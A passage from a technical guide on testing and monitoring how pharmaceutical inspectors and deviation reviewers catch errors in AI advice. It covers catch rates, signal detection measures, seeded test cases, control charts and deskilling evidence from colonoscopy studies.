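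Inspectors examine each container in a test set repeatedly, without knowing the earlier results. Posset and colleagues recommend at least ten inspections per container. The share of inspections in which they reject a container is its rejection probability. Containers with a probability of at least 0.7 form the "reject zone", those below 0.3 form the "accept zone" and the rest are "grey". The reject zone efficiency is the average rejection probability of the containers in the reject zone. A machine passes if its average for the same containers is at least as high as the inspectors'.

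Suppose inspectors examine four vials ten times each and reject them 10, 9, 8 and 7 times, for a reject zone efficiency of 85%. A machine that rejects the same vials 10, 10, 9 and 6 times averages 87.5% and passes, even though it did worse than the inspectors on the vial they rejected least often. Ten inspections also leave some doubt about which vials belong in the reject zone. A vial with a true rejection probability of 0.65 has about a 50% chance of being rejected at least seven times out of ten.

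Knapp showed that at most 25% of the containers in the set should be defective. Posset and colleagues report that kits usually contain about 10%, to avoid making inspectors too ready to reject. Even 10% is far more than inspectors usually see, as Shabushnig told PharmTech that total rejection rates are typically 1–2%.

A firm can extend the method to AI advice by showing inspectors the same vial with different marks. Suppose 20 inspectors examine a vial with a faint crack without advice, and 14 reject it. Another 20 see it marked "reject", and 19 reject it. A third group of 20 sees it marked "accept", and only seven reject it. The false "accept" halves the rejection probability from 0.70 to 0.35. About six of that group's 13 misses would probably have happened without advice, so the mark accounts for the other seven.

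The firm needs different inspectors for each mark because someone who has already examined the vial might remember it. The results therefore show how advice affects inspectors as a group, so the firm still needs a separate test for each individual.

### A test set with right and wrong advice

A test for one inspector should include vials with correct marks, wrong marks and no marks. The following invented set has 720 vials, of which 10% are defective. At ten seconds per vial, the inspector could complete it in four half-hour sessions with breaks. One session would have no advice, and the other three would mix right and wrong marks.

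| Advice shown | Defective vials | Good vials | What the firm can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 162 | Unaided skill |
| Correct | 30 | 462 | Wrongful override rate |
| Wrong | 24 | 24 | Catch rate, separately for defective and good vials |

The unaided session shows whether an inspector who accepts cracked vials lacks skill or relies too much on the model. Without it, either problem would appear only as a low catch rate.

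The set should cover the same subgroups as the model test, such as glass types and kinds of defect, and its wrong marks should be on defects the model actually misses. However, one person's results for a subgroup will be uncertain. If the 24 defective vials with a false "accept" include eight hairline cracks and the inspector finds all eight, the exact confidence interval for the detection rate in that subgroup still extends down to 0.63. The firm can pool results from several inspectors to see which defects are a problem for the whole group.

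ECA Academy recommends keeping the kit the same so that the firm can compare results over time. But inspectors may come to recognise individual vials, and Posset and colleagues advise using invisible codes instead of readable numbers. With AI advice, the firm can also keep the same vials and change which ones carry wrong marks. Remembering a mark will not help if the vial is marked "accept" this year and "reject" next year. The firm should also check the vials, at least every six months according to the guide, because a good vial may have cracked in storage.

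Posset and colleagues train inspectors with a separate kit that contains only defective containers. The trainee then works beside an experienced inspector, who re-examines every unit. On an AI-assisted line, the experienced inspector should do this check without seeing the model's marks.

Testing a deviation reviewer takes much longer. At 45 minutes per case, 40 old cases would take 30 hours. If ten of them came with a wrong proposal and the reviewer corrected eight, the exact interval for the catch rate would be about 0.44 to 0.97. Shorter cases would take less time but would no longer test whether the reviewer searches the store's history. Spreading full cases over several weeks would be slower but more realistic.

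### Who sets the pass limits

Clause 4.2 of the draft makes a process expert responsible for the model's acceptance criteria but does not say who should set limits for the operator. The firm must approve the model's criteria before testing, and they may differ between subgroups. The same expert could propose the operator limits, because these have to fit the assumptions behind the model's validation, and the quality unit could approve them. If the operators belong to the quality unit, the approver should be someone who does not take the oper​ator test.

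The expert needs two baselines. The first is how well qualified inspectors perform without the advice, since a firm should hesitate to introduce advice that makes people worse at finding a particular defect. The second is the catch rate the firm relied on to justify testing the model less. In the earlier example, a firm that tested its model on only 20 defective vials needed inspectors to catch at least 66% of the remaining errors.

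Requiring each inspector to prove that rate is impractical with a short test. An inspector would have to catch at least 21 of the 24 false "accepts" for the exact 95% interval to lie wholly above 0.66. Someone whose true catch rate is 80% would manage this only about a quarter of the time. The individual limit should therefore be set to identify clearly inadequate performance, and pooled results should be used to check whether the group achieves the catch rate assumed in the validation.

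The industry limit, which requires inspectors to detect every critical defect, has a similar weakness. An inspector who detects each of six critical defects with a probability of 0.95 will miss at least one in about a quarter of tests. The limit makes sense for defects that qualified inspectors almost always find, so the firm should establish how often they reject each defect before using it to pass or fail anyone. For these obvious defects, the limit should be the same whether the model marks the vial "accept" or "reject", so that inspectors aren't excused for missing an open crack because the software missed it.

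A limit on false rejects is also necessary, because an inspector could achieve a high catch rate by rejecting every doubtful vial. ECA Academy's *The Role of Visual Inspection in the Release of Parenterals* points out that a higher probability of detection brings more false rejects. A limit of 5% may be reasonable in an exam with many defects, but on a line that normally rejects 1–2% of vials, false rejects at that rate would multiply the losses.

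The firm should set the limits before anyone takes the test, because afterwards it will be under pressure to choose limits that its current staff can pass.

### Why the agreement rate misleads

The agreement rate, the share of the model's outputs that an operator accepts, is the easiest figure to collect because the software already records both the model's output and the final decision. It shows very little about how well the operator works. Suppose three inspectors each judge 1,000 vials as "accept" or "reject", and the model is wrong on 50 of them.

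Inspector A accepts every output. Inspector B corrects 30 of the errors but overturns 20 correct outputs. Inspector C overturns 50 outputs at random, which on average corrects 2.5 errors and creates 47.5 new ones.

| | Agreement rate | Correct final decisions | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector A | 100% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Inspector B | 95% | 96% | 60% | 2.1% |
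| Inspector C | 95% | 90.5% | 5% | 5% |

B and C have the same agreement rate, although B improves on the model and C makes the result much worse. A manager who considered high agreement a sign of reliability would prefer A, who adds nothing, and one who considered low agreement a sign of independent thinking could not tell B from C. Even a perfect inspector would agree with the model on 95% of these vials, because the model is wrong on the other 5%.

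Overall accuracy is more useful, but it differs by only one percentage point between A and B, even though B catches 30 errors and A catches none. The catch rate and the wrongful override rate show this difference directly, and the firm can enter them in the joint-performance formula described earlier. The firm should again calculate both rates separately for defective and good vials.

With more than two classes, an override can replace one error with another. If the AI suggests "minor" and a reviewer changes it to "major" when the right class is "critical", the firm should not count the override as a full correction. The firm may still want to record such overrides separately, because "major" leads to more investigation than "minor".

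### Skill and willingness to override

An inspector can raise the catch rate by getting better at recognising the model's errors or just by overriding more often. Signal detection theory measures these separately, treating a wrong output as the signal and an override as the response. The catch rate is then the hit rate, H, and the wrongful override rate is the false alarm rate, F.

Sensitivity, written d′, is a measure of how well someone distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias, written c, describes how reluctant they are to override. Both use z, the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

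d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

This sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator distinguishes the model's right outputs from its wrong ones, and is separate from the model's sensitivity to defects used earlier. A d′ of zero means that the operator overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate. A positive c means that the operator tends to accept the model's output, which is sensible to some extent when the model is right 95% of the time.

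Inspector B has a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of 0.9, while Inspector C has a d′ of zero and a c of 1.6. Suppose the firm tells B to be more sceptical, and B overrides more often without getting better at recognising errors. If B's catch rate rises to 80%, the wrongful override rate rises to about 7.5%. B would then correct 40 errors instead of 30, but wrongly overturn about 71 correct outputs instead of 20. The firm might accept this if the ten extra errors were cracked vials and the extra overrides only discarded good vials. To catch more errors without wrongly overturning more correct outputs, B would have to get better at recognising errors, for instance by practising on examples of the model's errors.

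These formulas assume that the evidence for right and wrong outputs follows two normal curves of equal width, which may not be true. They also fail for inspector A, because z has no finite value at zero. A common correction adds half a case to each count and one to each total. With this correction, A's d′ would be about 0.9, even though A never distinguished a wrong output from a right one, because the correction has a larger effect on the 50 wrong outputs than on the 950 right ones. The firm should therefore always report the underlying counts alongside d′.

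The same method can show how a mark affects the search for defects, with a defective vial as the signal and "reject" as the response. Suppose an inspector rejects 90% of defective vials and 2% of good ones without advice, but 70% and 0.4% when the model marks them "accept". Then d′ falls only slightly, from 3.3 to 3.2, while c rises from 0.4 to 1.1. The inspector can still tell defective vials from good ones almost as well, but needs stronger evidence before rejecting one. A large fall in d′ would suggest that the inspector is looking less carefully.

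### Appropriate reliance

The catch rate does not show whether an operator accepted an error because of the advice or would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases by comparing a person's judgement before and after seeing the advice. They propose two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
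- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both should be as close to 100% as possible. Suppose a reviewer first classifies 100 deviations alone and then sees the model's proposals.

| First judgement | Model's proposal | Cases | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62 | All right |
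| Wrong | Right | 20 | Reviewer switches in 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Reviewer keeps own answer in 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | All wrong |

Relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The catch rate is only 7 out of 18, or 39%, because its denominator also includes the eight cases in which the reviewer and the model were both wrong. Final accuracy is 81%, better than the reviewer's 72% alone but slightly below the model's 82%.

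The catch rate matters more for protecting patients, since a deviation classed too low does the same damage whatever caused the misclassification. The two reliance measures are better for deciding what to change. This reviewer resists most wrong advice, so warnings about automation bias would prevent at most three of the 11 accepted errors. Preventing the other eight would require better knowledge of deviations or better evidence.

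A firm can calculate Schemmer and colleagues' measures only where operators record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. The results describe that way of working, and may overstate how well operators use advice that appears on screen immediately, because recording a judgement first probably reduces anchoring.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) refine the idea in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation and treat the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones separately. They compare people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

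The three inspectors illustrate the difference, assuming the vials contain enough evidence for an ideal inspector to find all 50 errors. Inspector A loses 5 percentage points of accuracy by never overriding the model. Inspectors B and C each override it 50 times, as often as the ideal inspector would. Their losses of 4 and 9.5 points therefore come entirely from overriding some correct outputs instead of incorrect ones, so telling C to trust the model less would not help.

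A firm can also use the framework to weigh errors by their consequences, but it must then decide how many discarded good vials are as bad as one defective vial that reaches a patient. The firm must also estimate what an ideal inspector could achieve, which is harder for deviations than for vials. Most firms would probably do well to start with the catch rate and the wrongful override rate, and use the more demanding measures to investigate poor results.

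| Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Model output and final decision |
| Catch rate and wrongful override rate | The same, plus the right answer for each case |
| d′ and c | The same as for the two rates, with enough right and wrong outputs |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | The same as for the two rates, plus a judgement made before the advice |
| Guo and colleagues' losses | Information available to the operator, right answers and the value of each outcome |

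### Review time

Review time is a weak indicator of how well operators use AI advice. It is attractive because software can record it even when the right answer is unknown. But in the Siemens factory experiment described earlier, heat maps helped workers find more defects without changing how long they took, so review time would not have shown which group did better.

Differences in inspection time between people are also hard to interpret, because an experienced inspector may recognise a crack in three seconds while a novice looks for ten seconds and misses it.

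As with approvals of deviation reports, very short times are more informative than long ones. If the procedure requires five seconds against each background and an inspector decides after two seconds, the inspector has not followed the procedure. The firm can use such cases to decide whose work to examine more closely. ECA Academy advises against unlimited inspection time, even for difficult-to-inspect products, because inspection has to remain standardised.

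### Finding the right answer

Every measure except the agreement rate and review time depends on knowing which decisions are correct. Under clause 5.3 of the draft, the labels used to test a model should have a "very high degree of correctness", and could be verified by several independent experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. The same standard is suitable for testing operators, but equipment and laboratory tests cannot determine how a deviation should be classified.

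The usual substitute is an expert panel. Three experts could each classify the old cases alone, using the original records but without seeing the model's proposal, the original class or one another's answers. They would then discuss the cases they disagree on and record both the first votes and the agreed class. Anyone who helped decide the original class should stay off the panel for that case. The panel should also use only the information available at the time, because knowing that the cold store failed completely a month later would make the early warning look obvious.

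Experts will still disagree on some cases. It would be unfair to fail a reviewer for choosing "minor" when one of three experts still prefers it, so the firm could leave these cases out of the pass mark. But removing them all from the test would leave only easy cases, so the firm should report them separately and check at least that the reviewer recognised the doubt and referred the case to the quality manager.

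A cheaper method is blinded re-review, in which a second reviewer classifies a sample of finished cases without seeing the first decision or the model's proposal. The firm can also have reviewers reclassify some of their own cases several months later. If a reviewer classifies a case differently the second time, the class definitions may be too vague, or the reviewer may apply them inconsistently. A disagreement does not show which classification was right, so the panel would still have to settle those cases.

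Statisticians often summarise such comparisons with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the agreement between two people for the amount expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each person assigned classes at random but used each class as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

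Suppose two experts sort 100 deviations into "minor" and "serious". They agree that 90 are minor and two are serious. They disagree on the other eight, and each expert calls four of those serious. Their observed agreement is 92%, but chance alone would give about 89%, so kappa is only 0.29. If they had agreed on 46 minor and 46 serious cases, with the same eight disagreements, kappa would be 0.84.

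The value is low partly because serious deviations are rare, so a firm should not compare kappa between sites with very different mixes of cases. But it also reflects disagreement about serious deviations that is not apparent from the 92%. The experts agreed on only two of the ten deviations that at least one of them called serious. For ordered classes, a weighted kappa can give more weight to a disagreement between "minor" and "critical" than to one between "minor" and "major". Other versions handle more than two experts.

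A firm can also use the kappa between experts to judge how much agreement it can reasonably expect from a reviewer. If experts reach 0.6 with one another, a reviewer who reaches 0.6 with the panel may be as good as the experts. The comparison is fair only if everyone judged the same cases without AI advice. With advice, two reviewers could agree because both accepted the same wrong proposal, so their kappa would partly measure the model's influence.

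Independent experts can agree strongly and still be wrong. In the packaging-site case, a panel made up only of experts from the sterile plant might have underrated the same deviations that the model did. Including someone who knows packaging would help more than adding a fourth expert in sterile production.

A few errors in the reference answers can also make a good operator look poor. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 two-way classifications, and the panel wrongly labels 20 of the other 950. The firm now counts 70 model errors. A perfect operator would correct only the 50 real errors, and so would have a measured catch rate of 71%. Before failing an operator, the firm should have the panel recheck the errors the operator supposedly missed. The panel should also recheck some of the cases counted as correct, because rechecking only the supposed misses could raise the score but never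 lower it.

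## Monitoring operator performance over time

A qualification test shows how well an operator handled the model's errors on one occasion. Finding out whether the operator still catches them a year later is harder, because each operator encounters few errors when the model is accurate.

Suppose an operator decides 200 cases a month and the model's advice is wrong in 2% of them, or about four. To show with 95% confidence that the operator catches at least 95% of these errors, the firm needs 59 errors with none missed, because an operator who catches exactly 95% would catch 59 in a row only about 5% of the time. Collecting that many takes about 15 months. If the operator misses one, the firm needs 93 errors, which takes almost two years. By then the firm may well have changed the model or the screen, and the early results would describe the old process.

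Even an operator with a true catch rate of 98% would probably fail this test, with only a 30% chance of catching all 59 errors. The vial line in the earlier example needed a catch rate of just 66% after its small model test. Catching 40 out of 50 errors would be barely enough to show that, and collecting 50 errors would still take a year.

Vial inspectors encounter errors more often. In the earlier example, there was about one false "accept" per shift, or 59 in three months, but the firm does not know which vials were involved. When an inspector catches an error, the record shows an override, but a missed error looks the same in the record as correct agreement.

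### Four ways to get more data

A firm can add test cases, have a colleague re-examine finished cases, combine the results of several operators, or have people work without the model for a while. The table uses the same operator, who handles 200 cases a month and receives wrong advice in 2% of them.

| Method | What the firm gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seeded errors a month | 59 known errors in six months | Operators may recognise the test cases or become more alert |
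| Blinded re-review of a random 10% | One wrong output every two and a half months, on average | Very slow for estimating the catch rate |
| Pooling ten operators | 40 errors a month, if someone identifies them | A good average can hide one poor operator |
| Unaided sessions | Current skill without the model | No information on how the operator uses advice |

Re-review is more efficient if the colleague looks at every override and only a sample of the accepted outputs. Suppose the operator catches three of the month's four errors and wrongly overrides four correct outputs. The colleague can check all seven overrides in a day or so. The missed error is among the 193 accepted outputs, and a sample of 20 has about a one in ten chance of including it. Re-review therefore gives a good estimate of wrongful overrides but a poor one of missed errors. However, it can reveal kinds of error that nobody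 thought to seed.

Pooled results can hide a weak operator. If nine operators catch 95% of errors and a tenth catches 40%, the average is 89.5%. That may be enough to support the assumption the firm made when it reduced the model test, but patients whose batches the tenth operator reviewed are less well protected. Most firms would need seeded errors to monitor individuals, with pooled results and some re-review to check the process as a whole.

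### Seeding errors, and what airports have learned from it

A seeded error is a test case with a known answer and deliberately wrong AI advice, placed among an operator's ordinary cases. The closest established practice is threat image projection in airport security. The software occasionally adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to an X-ray image of real baggage that a screener is examining. It records whether the screener reports the threat and gives them feedback that real work almost never provides.

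Airports use the hit rate, the share of projected threats that a screener detects, to find people who need help. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass an image test before they resume work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport and cites earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%.

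Riz à Porta and colleagues also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's projected images. The screeners judged that 24% had visible faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems. The problems were much more common when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%). The researchers conclude that the system still serves its purpose, but warn that screeners might learn to look for the faults instead of the weapons.

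Deviation reviewers could also learn to recognise test cases. A seeded report might use last year's form or mention a product the site no longer makes, and a reviewer who notices will examine that case more carefully than usual. Someone who knows the site should update the details and check that they are consistent. The firm should also include test cases in which the model's advice is correct, because otherwise a reviewer who recognises a test case will know that the advice is wrong.

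Seeded cases also differ in difficulty. The airport researchers calculated how often screeners missed each threat image over a year, using an average of 376 projections per image. A drug manufacturer will have far fewer results per case, but can still use the same mix of easy and hard cases each quarter so that an operator's catch rate doesn't fall simply because the new cases are harder.

For text drafted by a language model, the seeded errors should include both omissions and false statements. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. A firm that seeded only wrong temperatures would not know whether its reviewers notice when a draft leaves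 out a deviation.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a target more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a visual search task. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

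Later experiments found the effect in other tasks. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes one in which people compared pairs of faces. They missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

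People may miss rare targets because their response bias changes, so they demand stronger evidence before reporting something they hardly ever see. Their attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches by 60 members of the public when targets appeared in 10% and 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Both explanations could be true, and both could apply to an inspector who has just seen 1,900 correct "accept" marks.

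Seeded results are hard to interpret because seeding makes errors less rare. Adding ten seeded errors to the 200 monthly cases raises the share of wrong advice from 2% to almost 7%. Operators may catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, and the measured catch rate would then be too high for a colleague who works without seeding.

Airport figures suggest that operators could miss real errors far more often than seeded ones. Screeners missed 12% of projected threats at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, while *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners looking for rare targets. Differences in the test items and working conditions may explain much of this gap, but a firm would be unwise to assume that its operators catch real errors as often as seeded ones.

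A firm can estimate how much seeding raises the detection rate by varying the number of seeded errors. If a group of inspectors catches 80% of seeded errors when there are ten a month and 65% when there are three, they probably catch an even smaller share of real errors when none are seeded. The firm would need to pool results over several months to distinguish the difference between those two figures from chance.

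If seeding does keep people alert, the firm may prefer to continue it permanently. The higher catch rate is then a real property of the process, but only while the seeding continues. Wolfe's group found some experimental support for this. They tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. On a vial line, this could mean inspecting known defects for ten minutes at the start of each shift, though inspectors might then reject more good vials.

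### Keeping seeded cases out of batch records

Seeding adds false information to a system meant to keep accurate records. The PIC/S text of draft Annex 22 does not mention seeded cases, so a firm would have to design its own safeguards and be ready to explain them to a GMP inspector.

For deviation reviews, the safest test case is an archived one with an agreed answer, new names and a batch number from a range the firm never uses for real products. The software shows it on the ordinary review screen but stores it in a separate monitoring database. When the reviewer submits a decision, the software records the decision in that database, notifies the reviewer that the case was a test and blocks any normal follow-up action, such as a batch hold or a message to production. The reviewer must not be able to copy the test case into a real investigation before being notified.

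Displaying wrong advice on a real deviation would be more realistic but much riskier. If the reviewer accepted a deliberately wrong "minor" classification and the software then failed to intervene, the firm's own test would have caused a real deviation to be misclassified.

On a vial line, the seeded item may be a physical object, such as a cracked vial. If left among good vials, it could reach a patient, so the firm should run its test vials between batches, after removing all product from the line. Staff count the test vials in and out, and an invisible code identifies each one. If 12 go in and 11 come out, production stops until someone finds the missing vial. If inspectors work from photographs, the firm can insert test images during a batch, much as airports do, because there is no extra vial to lose.

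Before the Qualified Person certifies a batch, the firm should do a final reconciliation to confirm that the number of cases on the review screen equals the real cases plus the seeded ones, and that no seeded identifier appears in the batch record or the reject count. The quality unit should approve the procedure. The firm should keep the seeding log for as long as it keeps the operators' results, because the monitoring cannot be verified without the log.

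### Finding a trend

A single month's result is weak evidence of an operator's performance, because an operator with a true catch rate of 80% will miss at least two of five seeded errors in about one month out of four. A control chart separates this chance variation from a real change by plotting each result against limits calculated from past performance.

Suppose a vial inspector sees 20 seeded errors a month and normally misses 20% of them, or four. The standard deviation of the monthly number of misses is √(20 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 1.8. A common upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, which is 9.4 here, so ten or more misses in a month would trigger an investigation.

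This chart is good at detecting sudden, large changes, but it considers each month separately. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small differences over time. With xₜ as the number of misses in month t, the running total is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 6)

The firm subtracts six because six is midway between the four misses it expects and the eight it would expect if the miss rate doubled. The total can't fall below zero, so a period with few misses can't hide a later decline. In this example, the alarm sounds when the total reaches five.

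If the inspector misses 4, 5, 7, 8, 7 and 9 errors in six successive months, the CUSUM total is 0, 0, 1, 3, 4 and 7. The CUSUM raises an alarm in the sixth month, although no monthly count reached the control chart's limit of ten. The next table shows the average time each chart would take to raise an alarm.

| True miss rate | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 385 months | About 600 months |
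| 30% | 21 months | About 12 months |
| 40% | 4 months | 3 months |

The top row shows false alarms, which are rare with both charts for one inspector. With 50 inspectors, the control chart would still produce one about every eight months. The other rows show that even the CUSUM needs about a year and 240 seeded errors to detect that the miss rate has risen by half. A deviation reviewer might see only five seeded errors a month, so the firm would have to accept a longer delay or chart the whole team together.

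### Telling a change in the operator from a change in the model

The seeded cases are useful here because the advice on them does not change. If the firm stores the incorrect marks as part of each seeded case, a new model version or a dirty camera lens does not directly affect those marks. A fall in the catch rate on these cases therefore suggests a change in the operator or the working conditions.

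Routine overrides are much harder to interpret. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 cases a month, catches 75% of the model's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs. When the model is wrong in 2% of cases, the reviewer makes about five overrides a month. If the model's error rate rises to 6%, perhaps because a new product has unfamiliar deviations, the reviewer makes about 11. The reviewer has not changed, but a manager might think they had become more sceptical. The number of missed errors also rises, from one a month to three.

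| What the firm sees | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| One operator catches fewer seeded errors, while colleagues are steady | That operator's skill, workload or shift |
| Everyone catches fewer from the same date | A change in the screen, procedure, lighting or staffing, or a new model that people trust more |
| Seeded results are steady but overrides increase | The model or its inputs |
| Results fall in unaided sessions too | Lost skill or poorer working conditions |

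To use these patterns, the firm has to mark every change on the charts, including new model versions, suppliers, products and shift plans. It should also retest the model on labelled cases, since the draft would require it to monitor the model and its inputs anyway. The causes can overlap. For example, a more accurate model may lead inspectors to check less, so a change in the model would appear as a change in operator performance.

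Some faults do not affect any operator's performance figures. The packaging-site case in Pharmaceutical Online, Sachin Bhandari's unverified account of a consulting client, is an example. Reviewers approved plausible ratings one by one, and only a comparison by site showed that the tool never rated one site's deviations above medium. Seeded errors copied from the sterile plant would not have exposed the fault, and colleagues re-reviewing a few cases could easily have found the low ratings plausible too.

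The comparison by site needs little data. Suppose 20% of deviations at other sites are rated high. A site with the same true mix would have no high ratings among 14 deviations about 4% of the time, and none among 30 about once in 800 times. At ten deviations a month, three months would be enough to justify a closer look. A packaging site may have fewer serious deviations than a sterile one, so a lack of high ratings does not show that the ratings are wrong, but it is a reason to have someone who knows packaging re-examine the cases.

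Firms should run the same comparison by product, shift and type of deviation. With 20 comparisons, on average one will look unusual at the 5% level by chance, so a stricter limit is sensible when there are many groups.

### Whether people lose the skill to work without AI

An operator who relies on a model's advice every day gets less practice in deciding alone. The firm needs that skill when the model is suspended, and the operator needs it to recognise wrong advice. Most of the evidence on whether the skill declines comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen.

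The best-known study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years of experience.

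In the same period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies done with AI and 22.4% of those done without it, but the rate with AI was no better than their rate before AI was introduced. A firm that began measuring only after introducing a model could see the same pattern and mistake a decline in unaided work for an improvement due to the model.

The study was observational, so it cannot establish that AI caused the fall. The two periods involved different patients, although adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The centres also became much busier, with colonoscopies rising from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to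 the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, thought the heavier workload might explain the fall. He also doubted that doctors with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. The difference affects the remedy, because lost skill calls for practice, whereas someone who has only stopped searching carefully may recover quickly once the AI is off for good.

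In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that moving effort from one part of a task to another is not harmful in itself, but becomes unsafe if an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. They proposed regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own work as generating a hypothesis and called for rigorous trials.

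A later prospective study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, but some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

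Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore disappear after the AI is removed. The Polish situation is more relevant to a drug manufacturer, whose inspectors will normally keep using the model.

Other studies do not support the idea of a general decline. A Japanese group tracked endoscopists using cumulative-sum analysis and reports in *Reply to Henry and East* that those with high detection rates kept their improved performance when they later worked without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, evaluated six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better. Both studies were observational. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found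 direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. The risk is plausible enough to monitor, but the evidence does not justify assuming that every inspector will get worse.

Monitoring unaided sensitivity takes more data than a firm might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, the firm needs about 200 defective vials before the change and 200 after it. The unaided session in the earlier test contained 18 defective vials, so the firm would have to pool results from about 11 inspectors each time. Budzyń and colleagues had 1,443 examinations and still considered the numbers too small to judge individual doctors reliably.

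In deviation review, the software can hide the model's proposal completely on a random 5% of real cases. The reviewer gets regular practice at deciding without it, and the firm can compare the decision with the stored proposal afterwards. Where they differ, a panel decides which was right. These cases also help to measure the model's current error rate, and the only drawback is losing the time the advice would have saved.

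### Responding to a poor result

The firm should decide in advance which results lead to which action, and check that a result is real before acting on it. Someone may have mislabelled a vial, or a reviewer may have chosen "major" in a case where the experts disagreed. This check should take days. If the firm debates the statistics for three months, it spends those months relying on a safeguard that may have failed.

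If the decline is real, the firm urgently needs to find out which earlier decisions it affected. Suppose a reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to 40% at some point in the last three months, and the reviewer handled 600 cases in that time, about 12 of them with wrong advice. The reviewer probably missed between three and seven of these 12, depending on when the decline began, compared with two or three at the old catch rate. The missed errors are among almost 600 accepted proposals, so colleagues should start with unreleased batches and then check cases classed as "minor" for temperature-sensitive products. If they find a serious misclassification in a released batch, the firm has to assess the risk to patients and may have to recall the product.

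The operator should meanwhile work with a second reviewer or on other tasks. Retraining helps if one person has trouble recognising certain errors, and the airport rule of requiring a new test before returning to work is a sensible model. Retraining will probably achieve little if everyone's results fell after the firm shortened the time per case. In that case, the firm should restore the time or redesign the review step, and measure the catch rate again.

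A poor result for the whole group can also undermine the validation. In the earlier example, the firm tested its vial model on only 20 defects, so the worst plausible sensitivity was about 0.75. If monitoring shows inspectors catch only half of the model's errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct rejects, the worst plausible joint sensitivity is 0.86. That is below the inspectors' unaided baseline of 0.90, so the firm can no longer justify the small test. If it tests the model on 100 defects and the model finds 95, the worst plausible joint sensitivity rises to about 0.93 with the same inspectors.

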